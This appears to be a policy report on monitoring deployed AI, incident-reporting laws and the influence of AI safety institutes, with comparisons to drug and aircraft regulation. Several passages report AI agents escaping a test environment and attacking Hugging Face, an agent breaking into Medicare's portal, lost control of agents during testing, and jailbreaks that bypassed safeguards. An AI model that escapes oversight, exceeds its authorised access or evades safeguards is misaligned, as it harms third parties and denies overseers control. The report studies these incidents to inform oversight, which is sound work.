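Usage data look like the best of these, but even a company with complete records has to find the dangerous uses among the harmless ones. If an automatic monitor catches nine of Heron's ten dangerous uses and wrongly flags one harmless use in a thousand, staff receive about 1,009 alerts that day, nine of them real. They can make the monitor less sensitive, but then it will probably miss more dangerous uses.

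### The tools that people give to AI agents

A government can learn a fair amount without asking companies for anything. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from AISI and Oxford, examined the tools that let AI agents do things in other software. For instance, a model can write an email on its own but needs a tool to send it. Many developers publish their tools in packages that follow an open standard, the Model Context Protocol.

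Stein searched GitHub and the Smithery registry and found 73,338 possible packages. Stein then removed duplicates, packages with no stars from other users, and entries that weren't genuine or didn't describe their tools, which left 19,388 packages containing 177,436 tools. They dated from November 2024 to February 2026. A language model sorted the tools by whether they let an agent read data, reason or take action. Fourteen people checked samples of the model's sorting and agreed with it 81 per cent of the time.

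Software and IT work accounted for 67 per cent of the tools and 90 per cent of package downloads. Tools that let agents take action rose from 27 to 65 per cent of downloads in 16 months, largely because developers adopted general tools for operating a web browser or a whole computer. Most action tools supported work of moderate importance, such as editing files. Finance was an exception, and the number of packages that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Financial regulators would want to know this early, and AISI developed the monitoring with the Bank of England.

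Public tools can give some advance notice of what large companies will offer. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024. Anthropic added its own version in April 2025, and OpenAI did so in August 2025.

The study has large gaps, most of which Stein acknowledges. An agent may never use a tool that has been downloaded. Stein had download figures for only about a fifth of the packages and had to assume that each download meant one use of every tool inside. The data exclude companies' private tools. The method becomes less informative as general tools spread, because a browser tool leaves the same download record whether an agent uses it to book a flight or to attack a website. Agents that write tools as they need them would leave no public record. By February 2026, 62 per cent of new packages already showed signs of AI help, up from 6 per cent in January 2025.

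Sources also differ widely on what people use AI for. In Stein's comparison, computing and mathematics made up 92 per cent of downloads of agent tools, 58 per cent of the text handled by OpenRouter (a service that gives developers access to many companies' models), 36 per cent of use of Anthropic's chatbot and less than 7 per cent of use of Microsoft's. Some of the gap arises because researchers classified the work differently. Still, an official who had only the download figures would badly underestimate how much people use AI for other purposes.

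### What practitioners lack

CAISI held three workshops on monitoring in 2025, which drew about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Rao and colleagues combined what they heard with a review of 87 papers. They divide monitoring into six kinds, which check whether a system works as intended, stays available, serves its users well, resists attack, follows the law and benefits society at large.

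Companies have long monitored ordinary software for faults, and the market for AI monitoring tools is growing quickly. But workshop participants didn't know whether anyone had assessed those tools, and had no accepted standard for what to measure. Wrong answers are harder to count than crashes, because the correct answer may not be known until months later, if ever. Records of a single task may also be scattered across several companies' computers.

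The report also describes information sharing between organisations, including about incidents, as immature. Each public database has its own criteria for what counts as an incident, and one participant complained that monitoring depends too much on what reaches the news. Another was unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to a conventional security flaw. Participants also mentioned a lack of incentives to report.

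Rao and colleagues collected opinions and published findings, so their report can't show how common each problem is. It also lists problems more than it explains how to solve them. Many of the problems arise because one company may train a model, another may run it and a third may build a product with it, leaving each with only part of the evidence.

### Putting the parts together

In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) proposed that governments link information about where companies build a model into products, how people use those products, and what harm or benefit results. This should help officials work out what caused a harm and what would prevent it.

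Suppose four hospitals each report one discharge letter in which Heron gave the wrong dose. If Heron wrote 2,000 such letters that month, the known error rate is one in 500, and the hospitals should probably stop using it for this. If it wrote two million, the rate is one in 500,000, which may be lower than the doctors' own error rate. The hospitals don't know the total, but the company running the model might. The firm that built the letter-writing product may notice that all four hospitals had installed the same update, in which case the fault might be in the product rather than Heron.

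Stein and colleagues made four recommendations. Governments should prioritise incident reports they can link to the use of a particular system. They should set up ways to get data, whether through voluntary agreements, legal duties or support for outside researchers. They should start asking for specific figures and hire people who can analyse them. They should also support technical aids, such as identifiers that show when an AI agent is at work and which developer is accountable for it.

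Stein and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks to the figures they suggest. Figures on usage by industry could reveal gaps in the market to competitors. Conversations that users agree to share come from an unrepresentative group. If companies had to publish how many requests they refused or accounts they closed, they might look less hard for misuse. These are good reasons to start with a few figures and drop those that prove useless, which is roughly what Stein and colleagues advise.

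Incident reporting has made the most progress since 2024, because several governments have put it into law. AISI's study of agent tools is an example of the analysis the paper called for. Some AI companies publish studies of how people use their products, but the companies choose what to measure. Identifiers for agents are still not standard, according to Rao and colleagues, and some kinds are easy to remove. Work to link these sources of information has hardly begun. The main American reporting laws require accounts of incidents but not the usage figures needed to judge how frequent they are.

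### Duties to report incidents

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require some AI developers to report serious incidents. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (*Trust but Verify*, 2026) describe California's law, SB 53, as a way to generate evidence for later policy while leaving companies to design their own safety practices. They say the law has inspired a similar framework in Illinois. The table shows where these laws stood in December 2026.

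| Law | What developers must report | To whom | How fast | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Since 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems | National market surveillance authorities | Usually within 15 days; 10 for a death, two for the most widespread or disruptive incidents | Duties for high-risk systems postponed to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
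| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

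The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the postponed European dates. The California deadlines come from the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack. The law firm Wiley describes the final New York law in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

It is unclear how many companies the Californian law covers. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, and only OpenAI as a large frontier developer. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

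California's AI safety law had its first big test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of a research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state judged the attack to fall below the threshold for reporting. The law defines catastrophic risk as involving more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, and it counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An attack by hundreds of agents that injures nobody can therefore go unreported, even though officials would want such a warning. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity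 incidents*.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November under laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. It also recounts OpenAI's claim that it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents "over 80 times" during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations. If the number is right, a threshold based on injuries can leave out dozens of smaller failures that together would show a pattern.

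Outsiders will learn even less, because California exempts incident reports from public records laws and will publish only an anonymised yearly summary, as *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Researchers won't be able to match an incident to a model, let alone to the number of people using it. In New York, a report has to give the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Those details can alert an official to an incident, but they aren't enough to estimate how often incidents happen.

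### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was researching public healthcare costs got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent needed no password because the server ran commands sent through a page meant for public data requests. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor the government had evidence that the agent had reached personal records. OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still checking in late September.

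The Australian government did not learn of the breach until 10 September, 84 days after it happened. Prime Minister Albanese said this took "way too long", Kobie reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026). According to the timeline in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI found the breach in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and evaluation work after the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI found it on 15 August, the company took 58 days to notice the breach and another 26 to report it.

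A reporting law could have shortened only the second delay, between discovery and reporting. The news would have come 11 days sooner under California's deadline of 15 days after discovery, and 23 days sooner under a 72-hour deadline. Either way, Australia would still have waited about two months. A breach that injured nobody would also probably have fallen below California's reporting threshold.

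Detecting the breach in June would have required checking records from that month. OpenAI later found the breach in its records of what its agent did, so a monitor that checked them as the agent worked could have raised an alarm the same day. The portal's operators may have had useful records too. Unusual commands arriving through a public interface might have revealed an intrusion, but not that an AI agent was behind it. An identifier attached to the agent's traffic would have helped show that, provided the agent couldn't remove it.

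OpenAI came across this case in records of its own training and evaluation, and it did not involve customers misusing a released product. Monitoring that starts on release day would have missed it, so a government that wants early warning also needs information about what companies' models do before release.

The Australian government also lost time. OpenAI had emailed a public inbox that staff checked once a day. They read the email on 11 September, told the country's cyber intelligence agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Even a prompt report may do little good if nobody is responsible for acting on it.

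### Grok's sexualised images

In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the House of Commons that AISI's testing before release "did not prevent Grok's production of over 3 million sexualised images". Grok is xAI's chatbot, built into the social network X. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that many of these cases were already illegal and that the government would enforce the law, according to the parliamentary record published by Westminster Brief.

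Dodds was right that testing didn't prevent the harm, but the exchange doesn't show that a test failed, because neither speaker said whether AISI had tested Grok's image tool. AISI's published work is mostly about other dangers, such as hacking and biological weapons. A tester who asked Grok for such an image could have learned in minutes whether it would comply, but it would have been much harder to predict that people would ask for millions of them.

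xAI could have seen that from its own usage data. A daily count of requests to alter pictures of real people, with a sample of the results, would have shown the problem growing. The more obvious statistic, the number of requests refused, could have been misleading, because a tool that complies with nearly everything refuses very little. Outsiders had evidence as well. Grok posted many of the images publicly on X, where researchers could sample them, and the people in the pictures could complain.

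Incident reporting would have been poorly suited to this case. Each image may seriously harm one person, but no single image looks like a national emergency, and Rao and colleagues found that incident records are bad at capturing harm spread over thousands of people. The Californian and New York laws are aimed at catastrophes and probably would not have applied. The EU's definition of a serious incident might have applied, because it is broader and includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

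The Australian government didn't know about the Medicare breach because nobody had read the evidence, which was in records the government couldn't see. In the Grok case, much of the evidence was public, so a regulator or an institute could have started counting cases within days, without xAI's permission, if it had been responsible for monitoring that kind of harm.

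## Who sees the findings, and what have they changed?

An institute without legal powers has to take its findings to someone who can act on them, such as the developer, a minister or security agency, a regulator, a government buyer or the public. Plenty of evidence shows that findings reach some of these audiences, but it is much harder to show that any of them would have decided differently without the findings.

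### Flaws that developers fixed

The evidence that findings have led to change is strongest for developers. Anthropic gave CAISI and AISI several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the programs it uses to spot and block jailbreaks, for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers found a range of vulnerabilities before and after release, and that the findings helped the company strengthen its defences. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that it had taken one business day to fix two flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in tests of unreleased models.

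Companies like to look cooperative, so their accounts deserve some skepticism. But the link between a finding and a fix is unusually direct, because a tester can show engineers an input that defeats the safeguards and try it again after they change the safeguards. The accounts leave out how many reported flaws the companies decided not to fix. If AISI reported 20 flaws in a model and the company fixed 15, the company could publish an accurate blog post about the 15 without mentioning the other five.

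Fixes like these also cost a company fairly little. A finding that might delay a release is a harder test of an institute's influence.

### The release of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in the second week of June 2026, after AISI had tested both. Fable 5, the version for the general public, has the same hacking and biology skills as Mythos 5 but stronger safeguards around them.

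On 16 June a member of the House of Lords said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of both models before the launch. The peer said some of these could have let a user extract instructions for producing dangerous substances, "yet the model was released by Anthropic regardless". Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the peer then asked the government to admit that voluntary cooperation was not enough and to give AISI the power to delay or prevent a launch.

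The minister confirmed that AISI had tested the models but neither confirmed nor denied what it had found. The minister said that the government had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) to advise companies and regulators, and that regulators in each sector were best placed to deal with AI risks. The minister did not directly answer the question about new powers.

Four days earlier, Anthropic had described the tests differently in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said that AISI, the US government, private organisations and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. It said that narrower jailbreaks probably exist for every model on the market, and that it had aimed to make successful attacks either limited or expensive and to catch them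 quickly through monitoring.

Both accounts could be true, because AISI may have found narrow weaknesses that Anthropic considered tolerable. Anthropic also described a universal jailbreak as one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. The peer was talking about dangerous substances, so the company's statement doesn't settle whether the peer was right.

AISI's testing of the models and Anthropic's subsequent release of them are well documented. The claim that the weaknesses were serious rests on a question in Parliament, and the peer who asked it gave no source. Anthropic may have fixed some of the weaknesses before the launch, in which case AISI's work changed the models, though not the decision to release them.

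Anthropic alone made that decision. In its launch post, it called the safeguards "robust enough for a general release" and said it had deliberately made them stricter than ideal, which meant they would sometimes block harmless requests. AISI could tell the company about weaknesses but had no say in how much weakness was acceptable. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies this as a general problem, because voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when the public and company assessments of safety differ.

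### Where the US restrictions on Fable 5 came from

The US government did act, but apparently not because of an institute's findings. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using the two models. To comply, Anthropic switched the models off for every customer. The officials' letter didn't explain their concern in detail, but Anthropic understood that they had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards.

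The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that researchers at Amazon found the bypass and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was in contact with White House officials soon afterwards. Anthropic examined the report that it believed was behind the directive, and said that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, which other public models could also do. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the problem down, but no published finding by CAISI or AISI supports the government's side. The US government had helped to test the safeguards before the launch.

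CAISI's evidence appears only later, when the government was deciding whether to lift the restrictions. Anthropic built a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". On 30 June the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had first agreed to a set of security commitments.

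CAISI's tests may well have helped the department decide, but the commitments could have mattered more. The account of CAISI's opinion also comes from the company whose product CAISI was judging. If the account is accurate, CAISI thought highly even of the safeguards that were in place when the government forced the model offline. In that case, officials either didn't have CAISI's assessment on 12 June or gave more weight to something else.

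Amazon's researchers seem to have got a model taken off the market within days, with the help of a chief executive who could contact the White House. CAISI had better access to the model and was part of the department that imposed the restrictions, but there is no sign that the department consulted it first.

### Ministers and security agencies

In Britain, findings about hacking go to the NCSC, which advises companies on how to defend themselves. The minister told the Lords that the government had given its advice because of the risks the new models might pose, "Mythos in particular". He or she also said that the NCSC and AISI had published joint guidance on preparing for frontier AI. This is fairly good evidence that AISI's work led to official action. But the minister added that basic precautions limit much of what the new models can do, and the NCSC would presumably have recommended those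 anyway. The tests probably made the advice more urgent without changing much of its content. The minister did not say how many companies had followed it.

Ministers also cite AISI's results in their arguments. On 7 September 2026 the AI minister made a written statement to the Commons (HCWS314) about AI's growing abilities and the summer's incidents. The statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), cited AISI's finding from May that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months. It then listed what the government was doing, including spending £115 million on two new programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and one to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

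Narayan didn't attribute the £115 million to AISI's results, and the money came from a wider defence investment plan. The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself look like a more probable reason for the statement than those results. AISI's clearest role is still to come, as it is due to supply evidence to ministers considering whether to tighten the country's cybersecurity rules for autonomous AI. A new rule that followed from one of AISI's tests would be much better proof of its influence than a mention in a speech.

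The version of the finding that reached Parliament also left out a qualification. AISI had described the trend as one in "our narrow cyber suite", but Narayan wrote only of "cyber tasks". The omission would matter a good deal if officials used the figure to decide when a legal duty should begin, though it hardly matters for deciding whether to spend more on defence, since progress was fast on any reading.

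AISI can also contact the prime minister directly. It wrote to Andy Burnham on 29 November, and his office published the letter the next day.

American security agencies depend less on their country's institute, because the June 2026 order gave them the main role in testing models for hacking ability. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* mentions reports that some officials had pushed to keep such work with the traditional security agencies. CAISI's findings may still reach these agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, but much of that sharing would not be public.

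### Regulators and government buyers

The best-documented contact with a regulator is with Ofcom, which regulates communications and online safety in Britain, but even this has little documentation. In February 2026 Narayan told MPs and peers that AISI "co-ordinates and often speaks to representatives in Ofcom". The uncorrected transcript, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), contains no example of an investigation or rule that resulted from this contact.

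It does contain an example of something other than AISI's work changing policy. The government had decided to seek powers to close a gap in the Online Safety Act, which didn't cover some AI chatbots. Narayan, the minister, attributed the decision to conversations across Parliament and the testimony of bereaved parents, and didn't mention AISI in that connection, though AISI may have contributed behind the scenes.

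Even with an excellent finding, Ofcom might not have been able to stop a model's release. When Baroness Chakrabarti asked which regulators could block an AI system in advance, the only example Narayan could think of was conditions on automated decision-making. Most British regulators check whether products already in use comply with the law, so a warning about an unreleased model would reach them before they could do much about it.

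Government buyers don't have this problem, because they can refuse to buy. In March 2026 CAISI signed an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for the US federal government and runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try out and adopt AI systems. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), CAISI will help develop ways to test systems in agencies' real work, before and after they are adopted.

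This could be the most useful route. An agency that wants an assistant to process benefit claims needs to know how often it makes mistakes with claims, which is closer to an ordinary product test than to a test in a cyber range. So far, though, the agreement is a promise to develop methods. NIST hasn't reported any purchase that an agency made, changed or cancelled because of those methods.

When an MP asked in June about independent security testing for the AI that public bodies buy, the British government pointed to a European technical standard that sets baseline security requirements (UK Parliament, 2026). Buyers can use a standard to decide what to demand from every supplier, but not to find a particular flaw in one supplier's model.

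### What the public gets to see

The minister told the Lords that AISI publishes its findings "so that others can see them". AISI does publish much of its work, but the public often can't find out which models it has tested. In January 2026 an MP noted that Google DeepMind had given AISI early access to Gemini 3, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, declined to give "a running commentary", citing "commercial and security sensitivities", and said that AISI aimed to publish results where it could.

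The government was less guarded in September, when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI before its release. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro, for *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release "only last week". It is hard to see why naming a tested model was too sensitive in January but acceptable when the government needed a good example. Knowing that AISI tested a model is also no reassurance without the result, and AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations.

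The American record is also lopsided because CAISI publishes mainly on Chinese models. Its views on unreleased American models tend to reach the public through the companies that developed them, as its praise for Fable's safeguards did. A developer can quote a favorable assessment and leave out a critical one, so the quotations the public sees may be more favorable than CAISI's assessments as a whole.

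MPs and peers can still use published findings to put pressure on a government, even when no official has acted on them. Peers repeatedly mentioned AISI's tests in the Lords debate on Fable 5, and the Commons business committee heard from AISI before recommending in November that the law be changed.

### Who decides what an institute works on

Ministers set AISI's mandate. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, explained the move from safety to security in a letter to a Commons committee chair. AISI would no longer cover bias or freedom of speech, and would concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle wrote that he had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing models, open or closed, wherever they came from. He also announced a new team on criminal misuse that would work with the Home Office.

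The change was narrower in practice than it sounded. AISI has since published studies of chatbots and voters, sycophancy in models, and whether AI makes office workers more productive. The main loss is its work on bias. Kyle said that other programmes in the department were dealing with bias, such as one that supports new ways of reducing discrimination. But that is a different job from testing an unreleased frontier model for bias, and it isn't obvious who in government now does that.

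A minister can properly choose which dangers a public body studies, since voters can remove ministers but not the AI Security Institute's researchers. It would be a problem if a minister could also decide which results were published. The institute describes itself as a directorate of a government department, so its staff work for ministers and it lacks the distance from them that a separate statutory body might have. When answering in January, Narayan did not say who weighs the commercial and security sensitivities, or whether a company can ask for a delay. None of this shows that a minister has ever suppressed a result, but it means that outsiders would have trouble finding out if one had.

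A foreign government can also interfere with AISI's work. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to hold back new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, says the White House wanted to make sure the systems were secure before companies shared them with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason: "Because they’re American companies".

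Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI got its access back after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report that the administration had withdrawn the request. Seventeen days is a long time when tests before release may last less than a week. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that AISI can still find problems in a model after its release, but too late for the developer to change the safeguards before launch.

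### Money, staff and Parliament

AISI doesn't need developers' money, but it hires the same kind of staff they do. In early 2024 it announced that it had recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri say it attracts top technical people although it pays less than the private sector. Someone who expects to apply for a job at Anthropic in two years might hesitate to write a damning report about Anthropic now. A rule that made staff wait before joining a company they had tested would reduce that conflict of interest, but would also make a lower-paid job even less attractive.

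The American institute has a small budget and no permanent director, so officials can ignore it more easily, and it has less protection if they dislike its findings.

Parliament ought to be a check on all this, but in 2026 the Commons business committee had difficulty getting a meeting with AISI. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to AISI's director on 7 September, the same day that Narayan told the Commons how AISI grounds policy in independent evidence. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained that the committee had asked to meet AISI in July, had waited almost two months for a reply, and had then been offered a date when MPs were away. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament", he wrote.

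AISI was dealing with the aftermath of its own security incident that summer, so this may just have been disorganisation. It did appear before the committee on 13 October, on a panel with senior officials. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) records that former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic gave evidence first, followed by representatives of four AI companies, so MPs could ask the companies how they worked with AISI before putting similar questions to AISI.

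### What should stay secret?

Some secrecy is justified because detailed test results can help attackers, and the existence of an unreleased model is commercially valuable information. If publishing a company's secrets led it to stop cooperating, the public would learn even less.

When an institute keeps most of its findings secret, outsiders can't interpret its silence. If AISI has published nothing about Heron, it may have found no problems, found serious ones, or never had the model. A hospital choosing between Heron and a competitor would want to know which. Secrecy also removes most of the pressure on a developer that learns of a flaw and releases the model anyway. It is still unclear whether that happened with Fable 5, because one peer's account conflicts with a carefully drafted company statement.

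Computer security researchers who find a flaw in a program have long told the developer privately, allowed time for a repair and then published. AISI and the NCSC have explored how far this approach could work for AI safeguards. It fits imperfectly because a developer can often block one jailbreak without removing the underlying weakness, so the details may never become safe to publish.

But the sensitive information is mostly in the details of the test methods. Once a model is on sale, an attacker or a competitor would probably gain little from knowing, for example, that AISI tested it for six days with the filters off and reported five serious flaws, and that the company fixed three before release. This information would be very useful to a buyer. AISI could publish that much for every model it tests and keep its methods private, though a company that dislikes the count of unfixed flaws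 could still withhold its next model from testing.

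## How do regulators in other industries get their information?

A medicines regulator can publish a harsh finding without worrying that the company will withhold its next drug from review, because the company can't sell the drug without supplying data. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear power and banks have similar power over the companies they oversee.

The table compares the AI institutes with American regulators in four older industries: the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and several bank supervisors, including the Federal Reserve. The last column leaves out the EU's AI Office, which has legal powers.

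| | Medicines | Aircraft | Nuclear power | Banks | AI institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces the evidence | The company, in trials to agreed rules | The manufacturer | The plant operator, plus inspectors' own observations | The bank; the Federal Reserve models losses in stress tests | The institute, in its own tests; the company, for everything else |
| Who pays | The company for trials; company fees for about half of the FDA's budget | The manufacturer for tests; mostly taxes on air travel for the FAA | Mostly the operators, through fees | Mostly the banks, through fees | Taxpayers |
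| What the state can demand | Trial data, records and access to sites | Design data, tests and records | Entry to the plant and its records | Almost any internal record | Nothing; access is voluntary |
| Who checks it | FDA reviewers, sometimes with outside advisers | FAA staff, and manufacturers' employees acting for the FAA | Inspectors at the plant and visiting specialists | Examiners, some based at the bank | The institute's staff |
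| Who acts on it | The FDA, which can refuse approval | The FAA, which can ground aircraft | The NRC, which can shut a plant | Supervisors, who can restrict or close a bank | The developer, or another part of government |
| What the public sees | A summary of the evidence; reports of side effects | Accident reports, but little of the certification evidence | Most inspection reports, except on security | Stress test results, but not examiners' findings | Whatever the institute publishes |

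In all four industries, companies produce most of the evidence. The FDA reviews drug trials but rarely runs them. The AI institutes do much more of their own testing, partly because nobody has settled what an AI company should have to prove.

### Medicines and the agreed outcome

*Safe before sale* (2023), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, examines whether the FDA's methods would suit general-purpose AI models. Its main example is high-risk medical software, though it also draws on drug regulation.

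Before a company tests a product on people, it has to agree with the FDA on the outcomes it will measure, called endpoints. In the study's invented example, a company wants to sell software that guides a robotic arm to a vein to take blood. It plans to try the software on 750 patients, 50 at each of 15 sites, and aims for 98 per cent accuracy, which allows up to 15 mistakes. If the software made 40, the company couldn't switch to a measure on which the software looked better. DeepSeek was under no such constraint when it published results for V4 Pro that left out the tests on which CAISI later found the model weak.

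Drug trials usually have three phases. In the first, researchers look for a safe dose by giving the drug to fewer than 100 people. In the second, they give it to up to several hundred people to study whether it works and what side effects it has. The third can involve 3,000 people and last up to four years. FDA staff then review the data, and can inspect the company's records and sites before they decide whether to approve the drug.

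Even a trial with 3,000 volunteers can miss a rare side effect. If none of them has it, the true rate could still be about one in 1,000, which would mean about 1,000 cases among a million patients. The FDA therefore also requires companies to report harm after a product goes on sale. AI tests that find no failures have the same statistical limit, but lawmakers have only begun to require such reports from AI developers.

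The FDA had a budget of about $8 billion in 2023, around half of it from mandatory company fees. Although companies pay these fees, they can't threaten to switch to a more lenient reviewer, as they could with a private auditor. But the FDA still depends on industry for expertise. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, about a quarter of its advisory committee members had conflicts of interest over five years. The FDA also has legal access to patient data and sometimes internal emails, but it releases only a summary to the public.

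The FDA gained these powers slowly and mostly after disasters. Bills to strengthen it failed in Congress between 1930 and 1937. Then a medicine made with a toxic solvent killed more than 100 people, and in 1938 Congress required a review before sale. Until 1962, companies didn't have to provide substantial evidence that their drugs worked.

The comparison between drug trials and AI evaluations is weakest on endpoints, the outcomes a trial measures. A drug has a stated use and a known group of patients, so reviewers can weigh its benefits against its harms. A hospital might use an AI model to write letters, while a student uses the same model for homework and a criminal uses it to look for flaws in software. No single outcome would show that the model is safe for all these uses. Patients also don't usually try to make a drug dangerous, whereas an attacker will keep looking for weaknesses that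 an AI evaluation missed.

The Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledges that the FDA assesses products in narrow contexts, but wants general-purpose models to need approval before release. It would begin with light approval requirements and strong transparency rules, then set firmer thresholds as regulators learn. The AI Now Institute (2024), an American research group, thinks the FDA's approach fits specific applications best and could prove unworkable for the general-purpose models those applications are built on. It still sees the appeal of making the manufacturer prove safety, because enforcement often comes long after the harm, a point it makes about drugs.

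AI Now seems right that a regulator couldn't sensibly certify Heron as "safe and effective". But a regulator could set an endpoint for a narrower question, such as how much Heron helps beginners with a hard laboratory task. Someone would still have to decide how much help is too much, and a trial lasting years would be useless for a model that its developer replaces after two months.

The maker of a medical device can sometimes get FDA approval by showing that the device resembles one already on the market. AI developers would probably want a similar shortcut. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns of "predicate creep", in which each generation of a device differs only a little from the last, but the newest is very different from anything the FDA examined thoroughly. A similar reliance on an old approval contributed to the worst recent failure in aircraft certification.

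### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967. In 2017 it approved the 737 MAX, the twelfth derivative of the original, as an amendment to that design. The MAX had larger engines that changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and in October 2018 and March 2019 false sensor readings set it off repeatedly. Two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

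The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, blames both Boeing and the FAA. The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees check designs on its behalf. Boeing paid these "authorized representatives", but they were supposed to act for the FAA. The committee documented four instances in which they did not.

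In one case, from 2013, a representative accepted a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. Boeing had warned in its notes that calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". In another case, four representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and had found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance is based on pilots responding within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA about the result, which Boeing had no legal duty to share.

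In a 2016 Boeing survey of its representatives, 39 per cent of respondents perceived "undue pressure" and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the survey to the committee, which had also received about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA and others.

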